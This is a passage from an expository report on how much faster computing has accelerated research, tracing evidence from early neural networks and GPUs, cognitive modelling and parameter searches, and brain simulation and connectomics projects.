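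The 1989 workstation could have run every version in the table, so these particular ideas were missing because nobody had yet thought of them or put them together, not because of the hardware. Karpathy chose them with 33 years of hindsight, and a researcher in 1989 with the same laptop would have had to find them among many others that don't work. Testing thousands of variants instead of one would surely have helped, but the exercise doesn't show by how much.

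Karpathy also ran out of easy improvements. Some later inventions, such as ways of keeping signals stable as they pass through many layers, matter mostly in much larger networks. A researcher in 1989 who knew today's methods would therefore have made quick progress at first, then needed a bigger computer to make more.

Research was slow in the next decade. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, recalls that training a simple convolutional network in the 1990s could take weeks. LeCun's group at Bell Labs also built special chips for neural networks, and one of them, ANNA, ran a digit-reading network about 500 times as fast as the best workstations. That made the finished program faster, but LeCun concludes that specialised hardware does not enable new methods, because a chip designed for an existing network often can't run the new one a researcher wants to try.

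### The move to graphics chips

Graphics chips (GPUs) suited researchers much better because they were cheap, programmable and already sold for video games. Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, used one to train deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled examples one layer at a time. Training ran 12 to 72 times as fast as on a dual-core processor. For a network with 45 million weights, training on a million examples took more than a day on the dual-core processor and 29 minutes on the GPU. The time to train a network with about 100 million weights fell from several weeks to around a day.

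Raina and colleagues report that slow training led researchers to use small networks or train on a fraction of the available data. They list published networks with 1.6 to 3.8 million weights. Some researchers wrote entire papers about ingenious ways to train one type of network faster. Moravec had similarly complained in 1976 that weak computers wasted researchers' time.

Raina and colleagues got this speed only after reorganising the training procedure so that the weights stayed on the chip. When they multiplied two matrices, each with a thousand rows and columns, calculation took only 0.5% of the 20 milliseconds and moving the data took the rest. Other groups could reuse much of this reorganisation, but someone had to do it before the extra computing power was of any use.

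A year later, a Swiss group used a GPU to test whether plain networks with many layers simply needed more training, which had previously been too slow to test. Researchers generally believed that back-propagation, the standard method of calculating how each weight affects the error, worked badly in such networks. They had developed complicated alternatives, including training the layers one by one before training them together. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained five plain networks, with two to nine hidden layers, on slightly distorted images of digits. The best network misread 35 of 10,000 test digits, compared with 39 for the best earlier method.

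A difference of four digits could be luck. The more useful finding was that the old, simple method worked about as well as the complicated ones. The best network trained for 114.5 hours, just under five days, and all five networks took 15 days in total. The GPU ran the main calculations 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor. Without it, the best network would have taken about six months and all five about a year and seven months. Few researchers would have spent so long on an idea that most of their colleagues expected to fail. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), the same group reduced the number of misread digits to 31 by combining several networks.

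This is some of the best historical evidence that more computing power speeds up research. Besides producing a stronger digit reader, the GPU let researchers settle a question about method that had influenced their work for years.

The best-known result came in 2012, when a convolutional network later known as AlexNet won a competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to name the object in each photograph from 1,000 possibilities. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, reports that the network's five best guesses left out the correct answer 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network had 60 million weights, and training it on 1.2 million images took five to six days on two GPUs.

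At that rate, one such machine could complete about 65 full training runs a year. The largest experiments were still slow because the researchers had used the extra speed to train a larger network instead of getting quicker results. This is like keeping the three-day wait in the earlier worked example and running a larger experiment. The researchers wrote that the chips' memory and the time they were willing to wait were the main limits on the network's size.

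Training on the same photographs later became much faster. In 2018 an informal study group that met during a deep-learning course wanted to know whether a new training method worked as well as its inventor claimed. The group entered a speed competition with ten days left and trained a model in three hours for $25 (*Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, 2018). That was about 44 times as fast as the earlier five to six days, although better software and training methods account for part of the difference. At that price, people outside the large laboratories could check a claim about a new method themselves.

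### Whether the ideas were waiting for hardware

Most of AlexNet's main parts were old. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) dates the first version of back-propagation to 1963 and deep convolutional networks to 1982, and LeCun combined the two in 1989. It then took more than two decades for most researchers to accept deep networks as promising. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the inventors of AlexNet say that many researchers had wrongly concluded that training deep networks from random weights was too difficult, when the networks had needed far more labelled data and "hugely more computation".

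LeCun suggests that slow computers also delayed the ideas themselves. Until the 1980s, most people who worked on neural networks used neurons that were either on or off, because multiplication was slow and such neurons needed only addition. Back-propagation needs neurons whose output changes smoothly, and these became practical only as workstations approached a million multiplications per second. If LeCun is right, people rarely develop a method that their computers can't run. Hooker's date of 1963 for back-propagation fits this account only partly, because somebody had the idea then, although it didn't catch on until the late 1980s.

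Several other ideas appeared or came into common use only around the time that GPUs made experiments cheap. Two of them were important to AlexNet:

- Rectified linear units, or ReLUs, are neurons that output zero for any negative input and leave positive inputs unchanged. In a test on smaller images, a network with ReLUs reached the same training error six times as fast as one with an older type of neuron. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that without ReLUs they could not have experimented with such large networks.
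- Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network memorised its training images too closely. A method that doubles a five-day run is much easier to accept than one that doubles a six-month run.

The timing suggests that faster hardware helped people discover dropout, but adding dropout also improved the 1989 network, and a workstation of the time could have run the network with it. Faster experiments may have led to the discovery, or the growing number of people working on neural networks may have made it likely anyway. The case for hardware is stronger for ideas whose benefit appears only at large scale, such as deep networks.

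ReLUs also show that the speed-ups from better methods and faster hardware can multiply. If a GPU makes each calculation 40 times as fast and a network with a new type of neuron needs a sixth as many training steps, the experiment runs 240 times as fast. Attributing the whole speed-up to hardware would overstate the effect of adding chips alone.

### The hardware lottery

The GPUs of 2010 were very good at multiplying matrices, which is most of what a neural network does, but much worse at programs with many different steps. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals.

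The available hardware and programming languages held neural networks back before later hardware helped them. Ordinary processors spent much of their time moving numbers to and from memory, and most of the special parallel computers built in the 1980s and early 1990s suited the logical rules that dominated AI research. Lisp and Prolog, the main programming languages of AI, also suited rules better than networks. Computing power grew enormously in those decades, but the growth helped some researchers far more than others.

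Two papers published a year apart show how much the type of hardware matters. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2012), Ranzato, Monga and colleagues used 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores to train a network for three days on 10 million images from the internet. Hooker reports that *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013) described solving the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Counting processors would therefore have been a very misleading way to judge which group could run more experiments.

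Capsule networks are Hooker's example of an idea that lost because it didn't suit the available hardware. Their inventors wanted to correct two weaknesses of convolutional networks, which struggle to recognise rotated objects and to represent how an object's parts fit together. A capsule network groups neurons into capsules, and each capsule sends its output mainly to capsules in the next layer whose outputs match its predictions. Ordinary processors handle these steps reasonably well, but performance "falls off a cliff" on GPUs and on Google's TPUs, another type of AI chip, because their designers optimised them heavily for matrix multiplication.

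The disadvantage grows as researchers compete. Two groups might have rival designs that each take 40 days to test on an ordinary processor. If a new chip runs the first design 40 times as fast and the second twice as fast, then in the next 40 days the first group can test 40 variants and the second group two. The first design will probably soon have better scores, even if the second would have been better after the same amount of tuning. Students and funders then conclude that the first design is better, and fewer people work on the second.

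With the new chip, the second group's experiments run twice as fast as before, but the chip delays their idea by drawing away colleagues and money and by raising the score they have to beat. A tenfold increase in computing power could therefore bring almost ten times as many experiments in one part of a field and very few more in another. It could even slow the whole field if it kept people working on a worse approach for long enough.

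Nobody knows whether this happened with capsule networks. They may have lost because they were a worse idea, in which case the chips did not hold the field back. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to say which ideas would have succeeded on different hardware. The example does show that the same chips can greatly speed up one line of research and barely help another. In this case, GPUs helped the line that went on to transform AI.

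### Data, people and missing failures

Photographs and GPUs became plentiful at about the same time. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes how Fei-Fei Li's team at Princeton assembled 14 million labelled images for ImageNet while hardly thinking about neural networks. Earlier collections had only tens of thousands, and a network as large as AlexNet would have memorised them.

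Karpathy's experiment helps to separate the effect of data from that of computing power on a small scale. Training the original 1989 design on about seven times as many images cut its error from 4.1% to 2.7%, without any newer ideas. But Karpathy also made 100 passes through the images instead of 23, so the run needed about 30 times as much computation and would have taken about three months on the 1989 workstation. Data and computing power were complements in this case, because researchers in 1989 would have struggled to use more images without a faster computer and would soon have run short of images with one.

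The number of people working on neural networks also grew. Around 2003 LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began an effort to revive the field, with workshops, summer schools and Canadian research funding. By 2007, two years before Raina and colleagues published their GPU results, enough researchers were interested to give the field its new name, deep learning. Open-source software then let newcomers repeat results without rediscovering all the practical tricks. LeCun lists better methods, larger datasets, cheap GPUs and this software as the four main causes of the revival.

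Researchers could also hold the field back when hardware no longer did. Convolutional networks had set records in several image-recognition tasks before AlexNet, but computer-vision researchers largely ignored them. The leading conference rejected one paper by LeCun and collaborators because it used neural networks, which the reviewers thought gave no insight into how to design a vision system. After the 2012 competition, almost everyone in the field switched within two years. More computing power helped change their minds by making an undeniable result possible, but faster experiments would not have made them pay attention sooner.

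The rapid growth in computing power after AlexNet also complicates any estimate of its benefit. The computing power used by the largest AI projects doubled about every three months in the years to 2018. Garfinkel (2019), in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, points out that if computing power was growing faster than people had thought, they must have been overestimating how much progress each increase brought. Garfinkel adds that the pace of research may depend more on the computing power available to a typical talented researcher than on the amount used by the largest project, and the amount available to a typical researcher probably grew less.

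Finally, histories mostly record successes. Laboratories that buy much faster machines and discover nothing new rarely write about it, though LeCun's account of the Bell Labs chips is an exception. An estimate of the average benefit would have to include all such laboratories, and nobody has counted them. Leaving them out makes more computing power look more reliably useful than it was. It also hides a benefit, because faster machines can let a researcher learn in five days instead of six months that an idea doesn't work.

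## Evidence from cognitive science

AI researchers usually want a program that scores better. Cognitive scientists write programs to learn how people think, so they may learn more from a program that makes the same mistakes as people than from one that makes none. More computing power can help them work out what a theory predicts, but they still need data on people's behaviour to compare with the predictions, and a close match doesn't prove that the theory is true.

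### Why fitting a model can be expensive

A computational model of cognition is a theory of a mental process written as a program. Fum and colleagues (2007) point out that a program won't run until its author has defined every step and set every parameter, such as how quickly a memory fades. Researchers can rarely derive these values from the theory, so they have to choose values that fit their volunteers' behaviour.

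When no formula gives the probability of a choice, the computer has to simulate the experiment for every combination of parameter values. A model with five parameters, each tried at ten values, needs 100,000 simulations. If the model includes random variation, each combination needs several runs to estimate its average behaviour. At ten runs per combination and two minutes per run, the search would take one processor almost four years. Adding a sixth parameter would increase that to 38 years. With this method, a tenfold increase in computing power lets the researcher add one parameter.

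The figures of ten runs and two minutes come from a model described in Moore (2010), *Cognitive Model Exploration and Optimization*. It simulated a task in which people see a symbol and respond with the digit paired with it. The model improved with practice, so each run had to simulate all 32 sessions. The model had seven parameters, and Moore calculated that testing every combination of ten values for each would occupy 512 processor cores for 271 days.

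### Neural networks as models of the mind

Connectionist models explain thinking as the activity of a neural network. In *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science*, McClelland (2009) describes two occasions when slow computers held these models back.

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt simulated the Perceptron, a network that learned from experience, on an IBM 704 that performed 4,000 FLOP per second. He tested a way to train the connections leading into the network's middle layer and found a slight effect in the right direction, but wrote in 1961 that further runs would cost too much. A working procedure for training these connections came into use about 25 years later. By 2008, an ordinary desktop computer could do a year of the IBM 704's work in under ten seconds.

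More runs might not have helped Rosenblatt much, though. The Perceptron used on-or-off units, which rule out back-propagation. LeCun said researchers used such units because multiplication was slow, but McClelland traces them to a theory that combined neurophysiology with logic. If McClelland is right, a faster machine would have let Rosenblatt test more versions of a method that lacked the crucial idea.

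The other occasion involved David Rumelhart, who helped develop back-propagation. He first tried it on a small problem called XOR, in which the network must respond when exactly one of two inputs is on. After several hours the computer had not solved it, and he concluded that the method didn't work. About a year later, he left the program running overnight on a faster computer, and by morning it had solved the problem. McClelland tells this story from memory, and a longer run on the old computer might have worked too. Still, it shows how slow experiments can lead a researcher to dismiss a method that works.

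Once back-propagation was available, psychologists used it to model many abilities. In 1989 Mark Seidenberg and McClelland published a network that learned to pronounce written words and matched the results of many reading studies. Critics then tested it on invented words. For some sets of these, people give the regular pronunciation about 95% of the time, but the network did so only about 60% of the time. The critics concluded that reading requires two separate procedures, one for regular words and one for exceptions. In 1996 McClelland and others changed how a very similar network represented letters and sounds, and it read both exceptions and invented words about as well as people do. The seven-year argument depended on this choice of representation, which the researchers would have had to make themselves even with a bigger computer.

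Some useful models need hardly any computing. Two changes to a task might each slow people's responses by 50 milliseconds, and together slow them by 100. Psychologists used to conclude from this pattern that the changes affect separate mental stages, each of which finishes before the next begins. In 1979 McClelland undermined this standard way of interpreting reaction times by showing, with a few simple equations, that a process in which information flows continuously between stages can produce the same pattern.

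### Parameter searches on borrowed computers

By the 2000s, some cognitive scientists had models too large for their own computers. Many of them used ACT-R, a program that combines general theories of memory, perception and action and lets researchers build models of particular tasks from them. Gluck, Scheutz and colleagues (2007) used ACT-R in *Combinatorics Meets Processing Power* to study how lack of sleep affects performance.

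Researchers tried 12,096 combinations of three parameters for a simple reaction-time task. This took five laboratory computers nearly a month, partly because the computers sat idle at night and on weekends until someone came in to start the next batch. For a mental arithmetic task, the researchers used a US Air Force supercomputer, which tested 118,482 combinations in under 45 hours. The laboratory's own computers would have taken an estimated year and a half. A search of almost 1.8 million combinations took eight and a half days. The researchers would not have attempted it on the laboratory's computers, because it would have taken ten years or more.

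The same laboratory also ran cognitive models on idle computers volunteered by the public. Harris, Gluck and colleagues described the system in *MindModeling@Home* and called computing requirements "an impediment to progress". In its first two years, to 2009, the system completed more than 50 jobs, most involving millions of model runs. Over 3,000 machines took part, with 200 to 900 typically available at once.

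A better search method could replace much of this computing. Moore wrote a program that sampled the whole range of parameters sparsely, then concentrated on regions where the model behaved most like people. On the reaction-time model, it needed about a hundredth as many runs as the full search, and its best parameters fitted the human data almost as well. An earlier "intelligent" method tested most of the combinations anyway, and it took four times as long as the full search because it kept submitting small jobs that waited in the supercomputer's queue.

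The searches in these projects became very much faster, but the gains in knowledge were more modest. The month-long search had already produced Gluck and colleagues' main finding, a tentative link between fatigue and two of ACT-R's parameters. They had also identified five versions of the model, with slightly different strategies, that each resembled some of the participants. The data for that task came from 13 people who each completed 44 sessions during 88 hours without sleep. More computing power lets researchers test more explanations of those sessions, but it doesn't provide data from more people.

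### Sampling instead of searching every combination

Cognitive scientists also began to use Bayesian methods, which calculate how probable each explanation is given the data. Hierarchical Bayesian models are especially useful when each volunteer provides only a little data. If 100 people make 30 choices each, separate estimates of each person's learning rate would be very noisy. A hierarchical model estimates the individual learning rates together with their range across the group, and moves implausibly extreme individual estimates towards the group average.

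Such a model has more than 100 unknown numbers that depend on one another. Trying ten values of each would mean testing more than 10^100 combinations, which no foreseeable computer could do. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that physicists introduced in the 1950s, instead takes a random walk through the possible values. At each step the computer proposes a small change and is more likely to accept it if the new values explain the data better. After enough steps, the share of time the walk has spent near each value approximates that value's probability.

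Researchers needed both MCMC and fast computers, because the full search was infeasible on any machine and MCMC was too slow for many problems on the machines of the time. McClelland cites Amy Perfors and colleagues, who compared several possible grammars to see which best explained a few hours of recorded speech. One part of a related follow-up took 352 hours, or nearly 15 days. Ten years earlier, it would have taken about 15 months, at McClelland's assumed rate of one doubling in speed every two years.

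Faster processors help with this more than additional ones, because each step of the walk starts where the last one ended. A researcher with ten processors can run ten walks at the same time and check that they agree, but each walk still needs time to reach the probable values.

### Larger experiments and more flexible theories

Researchers could later collect much larger datasets by recruiting volunteers over the internet. Joshua Peterson and colleagues used one to study risky choice in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, published in *Science* in 2021. The dataset covered nearly 10,000 different choices between two gambles, such as a guaranteed $20 and a 50% chance of $50.

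Theories of risky choice usually include a curve for how much people value different amounts of money, and often another for how they weigh probabilities. Researchers used to choose the formula for each curve themselves. Peterson and colleagues had neural networks learn the curves instead, but required each network to combine them according to a particular theory. This let them test a whole family of theories at once. The best predictions came from models in which people's evaluation of one gamble depends on the other gamble on offer.

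Computing power made it practical to train the networks, but the method also needed the large experiment. With only a few dozen problems, many different curves would have fitted the choices equally well, and faster training would not have shown which one was right.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) extended this approach from one type of decision to many in *Centaur*. They collected 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and more than 10 million choices, and rewrote them as text. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on the choices of 90% of the participants. Fine-tuning took about five days on one A100, an older data-centre GPU than the H100. That is only about 120 chip-hours, although Meta had already used far more computing power to train Llama itself.

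The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the remaining participants' choices better than existing cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. On average, it gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialised cognitive models and 56% for Llama without the fine-tuning. Centaur also did better than Llama and a cognitive model when the experimenters changed a task's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a two-option task.

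Before it was trained on the experiments, Llama, a very large network, predicted people's choices about as well as small models that psychologists had written by hand. Most of Centaur's advantage appeared only after a round of training that took fairly little computing power and used data on human choices that other researchers had collected over decades.

### Whether Centaur explains anything

Binz and colleagues described Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, and *Nature* published their work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that the collection of experiments is a valuable resource, but that predicting people's choices does not make a model a theory of how people make them.

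Bowers also reports that Centaur behaves very differently from people in some simple tests. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly remember about seven, and it could respond in one millisecond when prompted to. Bowers concludes that researchers can't trust Centaur outside its training data. He compares it to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue one without revealing anything about the analogue clock's gears.

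Musslick and colleagues (2025) add that a model can predict a person's next choice from earlier ones and still fail to behave like a person when it has to make every choice itself. For example, if someone has pressed the left button nine times in a row, it is a good guess that they will press it again, even without knowing why. Centaur's accuracy seems to come partly from such patterns, since it still generally beat the cognitive models after other researchers removed crucial information about the tasks. Binz and colleagues did test Centaur on three tasks in which it made every choice itself, and its behaviour resembled the human participants'.

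According to Kritik Bakis, Binz thinks that researchers could use Centaur to try out experiments before running them with people, or to develop new theories. Both uses are reasonable. If Centaur predicts choices in some task much better than the best theory does, people's choices in that task must contain a pattern that the theory misses. Musslick and colleagues also think that an accurate simulator can be useful without explaining anything. But the critics are right that Centaur has so far raised the standard for prediction without explaining people's choices.

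### Programs that write theories

Other researchers now use language models to write explanations directly, as short programs that people can read. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly modify programs that predict how a person or animal learns from rewards. The computer scored each version against real choices and kept the better ones as starting points for the next round. The data covered 862 people, 20 rats and 347 flies, according to Deep Paper. For all three species, the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best models scientists had written, which had often taken years to refine.

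A much smaller search can also find good models. *Generating Computational Cognitive Models Using Large Language Models* (Rmus et al., 2025) reports programs that rivalled or surpassed the best models in the literature on several kinds of task. The method required fitting only 30 candidate models, three in each of ten rounds.

In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that predict choices, running each search for 100,000 steps. On five datasets from people, rats, flies and monkeys, their best programs predicted choices about as well as neural networks did, which earlier searches of this kind had not achieved. More computing probably helped, but the search method had also improved.

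The most accurate programs were too long and repetitive to understand, so Kasenberg and colleagues ran a further search for simpler ones. The simplest were on average simpler than the handwritten models, and most still predicted better. Reading them led to a discovery about how people repeatedly choose among four options to earn points. In standard theories, recent high rewards from an option all encourage people to choose it again. In the new programs, only the latest reward has that effect, while earlier ones encourage switching. The researchers then found this pattern in the data.

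This is the best evidence from cognitive science that computing power can speed up discovery itself. People had already studied the data intensively without noticing the pattern. The computer did work that would otherwise have required a scientist to invent, program and test one idea after another.

How the computer searches still matters a great deal. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes people made in coloured-grid puzzles, where they had to work out a rule from a few examples. For each mistake, the computer started from a program for the correct rule and looked for small changes that would produce the person's wrong answer. Trying more than 16 million single-line changes explained about 26% of the mistakes. A language model that proposed 15 sets of changes per answer explained about twice as many,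 partly because it could change several lines at once. The explanations suggest that people often settle for a simpler rule than the correct one, or for one that fits only some of the examples.

### Computing, participants and ideas

The benefit of a tenfold increase in speed depends on how often a project has to wait for the computer. Perfors's 352-hour calculation would take 35 hours, saving 13 days. A year-long project that ran it once would finish about 4% sooner. If the researchers had to run it ten times in a row, revising the model after each result, the project would take less than eight months instead of a year. Researchers fitting a simple rule that takes a laptop only minutes would hardly notice the difference.

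Data from participants have become a tighter limit for the most flexible models. In the study by Kasenberg and colleagues, neural networks predicted the monkeys' choices worse than a handwritten model did, probably because the monkey dataset was smaller than the others, which more computing power can't fix. Putting experiments online lets thousands of people take part at once, but this doesn't work for experiments with monkeys or for studies that keep people awake for 88 hours.

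The need for ideas is harder to measure. McClelland considers faster computers necessary but not sufficient for each new kind of cognitive modelling. In 2009 he expected computers to become another thousand times faster within about 20 years, but thought this would not change the field profoundly without new ways of thinking. Automated search is at least a new way of working, and it depends heavily on computing power. It may ease the shortage of ideas by producing many more candidate theories than people could write.

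Kasenberg and colleagues regard their programs only as hypotheses that scientists still have to evaluate. They say the hardest test would be to predict the results of very different experiments, including brain recordings. As the search for programs gets faster, running those experiments will take a growing share of research time.

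## Evidence from neuroscience

Neuroscientists use computing power to process data, run simulations and build artificial networks that predict brain activity. More computing power has clearly sped up data processing, where computers took over work people used to do by hand. The benefit to simulations and predictive models is harder to see, because researchers have too few measurements from real brains for either.

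### Simulating larger networks

Neurons send each other brief electrical pulses, called spikes, through junctions called synapses. Most large simulations treat each neuron as a single point that adds up its incoming signals and fires a spike when its voltage crosses a threshold.

In October 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished simulating one second of activity in a network of 100 billion neurons, slightly more than a human brain contains. In *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, he reports that this took 50 days on 27 processors, 4.3 million times slower than real time. The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, two kinds of electrical wave found in real brains. According to acamedia.info's *Large brain simulations*, the model left out plasticity, the ability of synapses to change with experience, so it could not learn.

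At that speed, ten simulated seconds would have taken more than 16 months. Later simulations ran much faster, but they differ too much in size and detail to compare directly.

| Simulation | Neurons | Hardware | Time per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 27 processors | 50 days |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 82,944 processors | 40 minutes |
| Parts of macaque visual cortex, 2025 | 4.13 million | 32 GPUs | 15 seconds |
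| Whole mouse cortex, 2025 | About 9 million, in much more detail | 145,728 linked computers | Up to 32 seconds |

The largest neuronal network simulation of its time, run on Japan's K computer, taught researchers nothing about the brain. It was meant to test the software and the machine, and the team connected the neurons at random, according to RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013). *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience* (2012) reports that smaller simulations on the same computer returned results within minutes, so researchers could work almost interactively.

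Researchers have a good scientific reason to simulate large networks. A neuron in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, gets only about half of its inputs from the small volume around it (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014, *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*). A model of that volume alone has to replace the other half with random or constant signals. A larger model can generate those inputs itself, but only if researchers know how the different areas connect.

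### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland simulated fewer neurons in much more detail. It began in 2005 with an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. According to Computerwoche's *Blue brain power*, one of the first runs simulated 25,000 simple neurons in 60 seconds, while networks of 1,000 had previously taken weeks on a cluster of ordinary computers.

The project's best-known scientific result came ten years later. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (2015), Markram, Muller and colleagues simulated about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in 0.29 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex. They measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of a sample of neurons, then used an algorithm to fill in the rest of the circuit from general rules. The model reproduced several experiments that they had not used to tune it. As the simulated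 calcium level changed, its neurons also switched sharply between firing together and firing separately. A fast computer could not produce this finding about how such a circuit might work until the researchers had measured the neurons and built the model.

Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, also helped lead the European Union's Human Brain Project. The project started in October 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years, and its most widely publicised goal was to simulate the human brain. In July 2014 critics sent the European Commission an open letter, which more than 800 people eventually signed. The critics objected to the project's management and to its narrow scope, especially after it dropped much of its research on cognition. Peter Dayan, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, called the goal of a larger simulation "radically premature".

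Markram's side argued that neuroscience had many disconnected results, and that building a model would show how they fit together and which measurements were missing. The critics doubted that anyone knew enough to build a meaningful model of a whole human brain, however powerful the computer. A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics in 2015. The Human Brain Project then changed its leadership and put more effort into shared databases and software. It ended in 2023 without producing a faithful simulation of the human brain.

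The money did help produce useful tools. In EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite*, the physicist Markus Diesmann credits the Human Brain Project with supporting NEST, the free program used for the K computer run. But the dispute was partly about which input was scarce, and the critics' answer has held up well. The Kavli Foundation's *Extreme Machines*, an account of a 2009 meeting between computer scientists and researchers from several other fields, had already noted that neuroscience has no "standard model" like that of astrophysics. Researchers who disagree on the basic rules can't settle them by running a larger simulation.

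### What limits the newest simulations

The 2025 mouse brain model ran on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. It divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments, so it captures how signals travel along a neuron's branches. Simulating ten seconds takes a little over five minutes. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* suggests using the model to study how seizures spread or how Alzheimer's disease damages networks, which researchers could previously do only with real brain tissue, one experiment at a time.

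So far the achievement is mainly technical. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity, detailed sensory input and the effects of neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how neurons respond. Adding them properly would require much more data than anyone has. Arkhipov thinks that a model of a whole monkey brain could already fit on Fugaku, but that making it realistic would take far more experiments.

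A still larger simulation has the same problem. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on most of the LineShine supercomputer. The team used brain scans to estimate each region's neuron count and how strongly regions connect, then drew the individual connections at random. They compared a normal version of the network with an epileptic one, whose neurons fired in more irregular clusters. They left out plasticity because there is too little evidence to set its rules across a whole brain. They also report a mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals that brain scanners measure.

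Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) conclude in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that memory and the connections between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing speed does. CerebroSim, for example, sustained 0.024 exaflops on computers with a combined peak of about 2.2 exaflops, or about 1% of their capacity. It sends spikes between processors in messages that average 357 bytes, but the network is efficient only with messages of several thousand bytes. A machine with ten times the FLOP per second but the same memory and network would therefore run such simulations much less than ten times as fast.

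Better software can save time without new hardware. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) cut the time to set up the macaque model from 686 seconds to 56 on the same chips. The simulation itself ran at almost the same speed as before. For a test lasting ten simulated seconds, the total wait fell from about 14 minutes to three and a half.

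### From microscope images to wiring diagrams

Connectomics, the mapping of every connection in a piece of nervous system, has gained much more from computing. Researchers chemically preserve a brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph them with an electron microscope. Someone then has to trace every neuron through the images and mark the synapses.

In *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986), White, Southgate and colleagues mapped the connections between a worm's 302 neurons by hand, which took more than a decade. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this cost $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent projects on young zebrafish. They attribute the drop to faster electron microscopy and automated tracing.

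To automate the tracing, people first trace some neurons by hand. A neural network learns from these examples which parts of an image belong to the same cell, then traces the rest of the brain. Accuracy matters because a branch can cross thousands of slices. If the software makes one mistake per 1,000 slices on average, it has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of following a branch through 1,000 slices correctly. With one mistake per 10,000 slices, the chance is 90%. People have to find and correct the remaining mistakes, which is called proofreading.

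Tracing the neurons in a brain takes a lot of computation. *An Interactive, Automated 3D Reconstruction of a Fly Brain* (2019) describes how Google used thousands of its TPU chips to trace an adult fruit fly's brain in images totalling more than 40 trillion pixels. Another group, FlyWire, traced the same images with different software and organised scientists and volunteers to proofread the result. The finished map, published in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024), has 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses.

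The proofreading took about 33 person-years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is less than half an hour per neuron. At that rate, one person could check all 302 of the worm's neurons in about four weeks. This comparison is rough because the two animals' neurons differ, but nobody would have attempted the fly's brain in this way without automated tracing. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that a map released in September 2026 covers the entire central nervous system of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons.

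The fly's wiring diagram also made a small simulation more informative than much larger ones. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) gave every neuron the same simple firing rule and took the connections from FlyWire. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and help start feeding. They then confirmed further predictions by activating neurons in live flies with light. This network is about 700,000 times smaller than Izhikevich's. Zanichelli and colleagues note that a single GPU can now simulate an insect's entire nervous system, but gathering the wiring data for the fly model had itself taken a lot of computing.

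Mammal brains are harder to map. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) maps a cubic millimetre of one mouse's brain, with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) uses the map and the recordings to show that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other.

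Software traced the whole cubic millimetre, but people proofread only a small share of the neurons. Photographing the slices took five microscopes about six months, and more chips would not have shortened that. A whole mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so reconstructing them would cost $7 billion even at the zebrafish price of $100 each. Zanichelli and colleagues consider proofreading an especially serious bottleneck for mammals because mammalian neurons are large and complicated.

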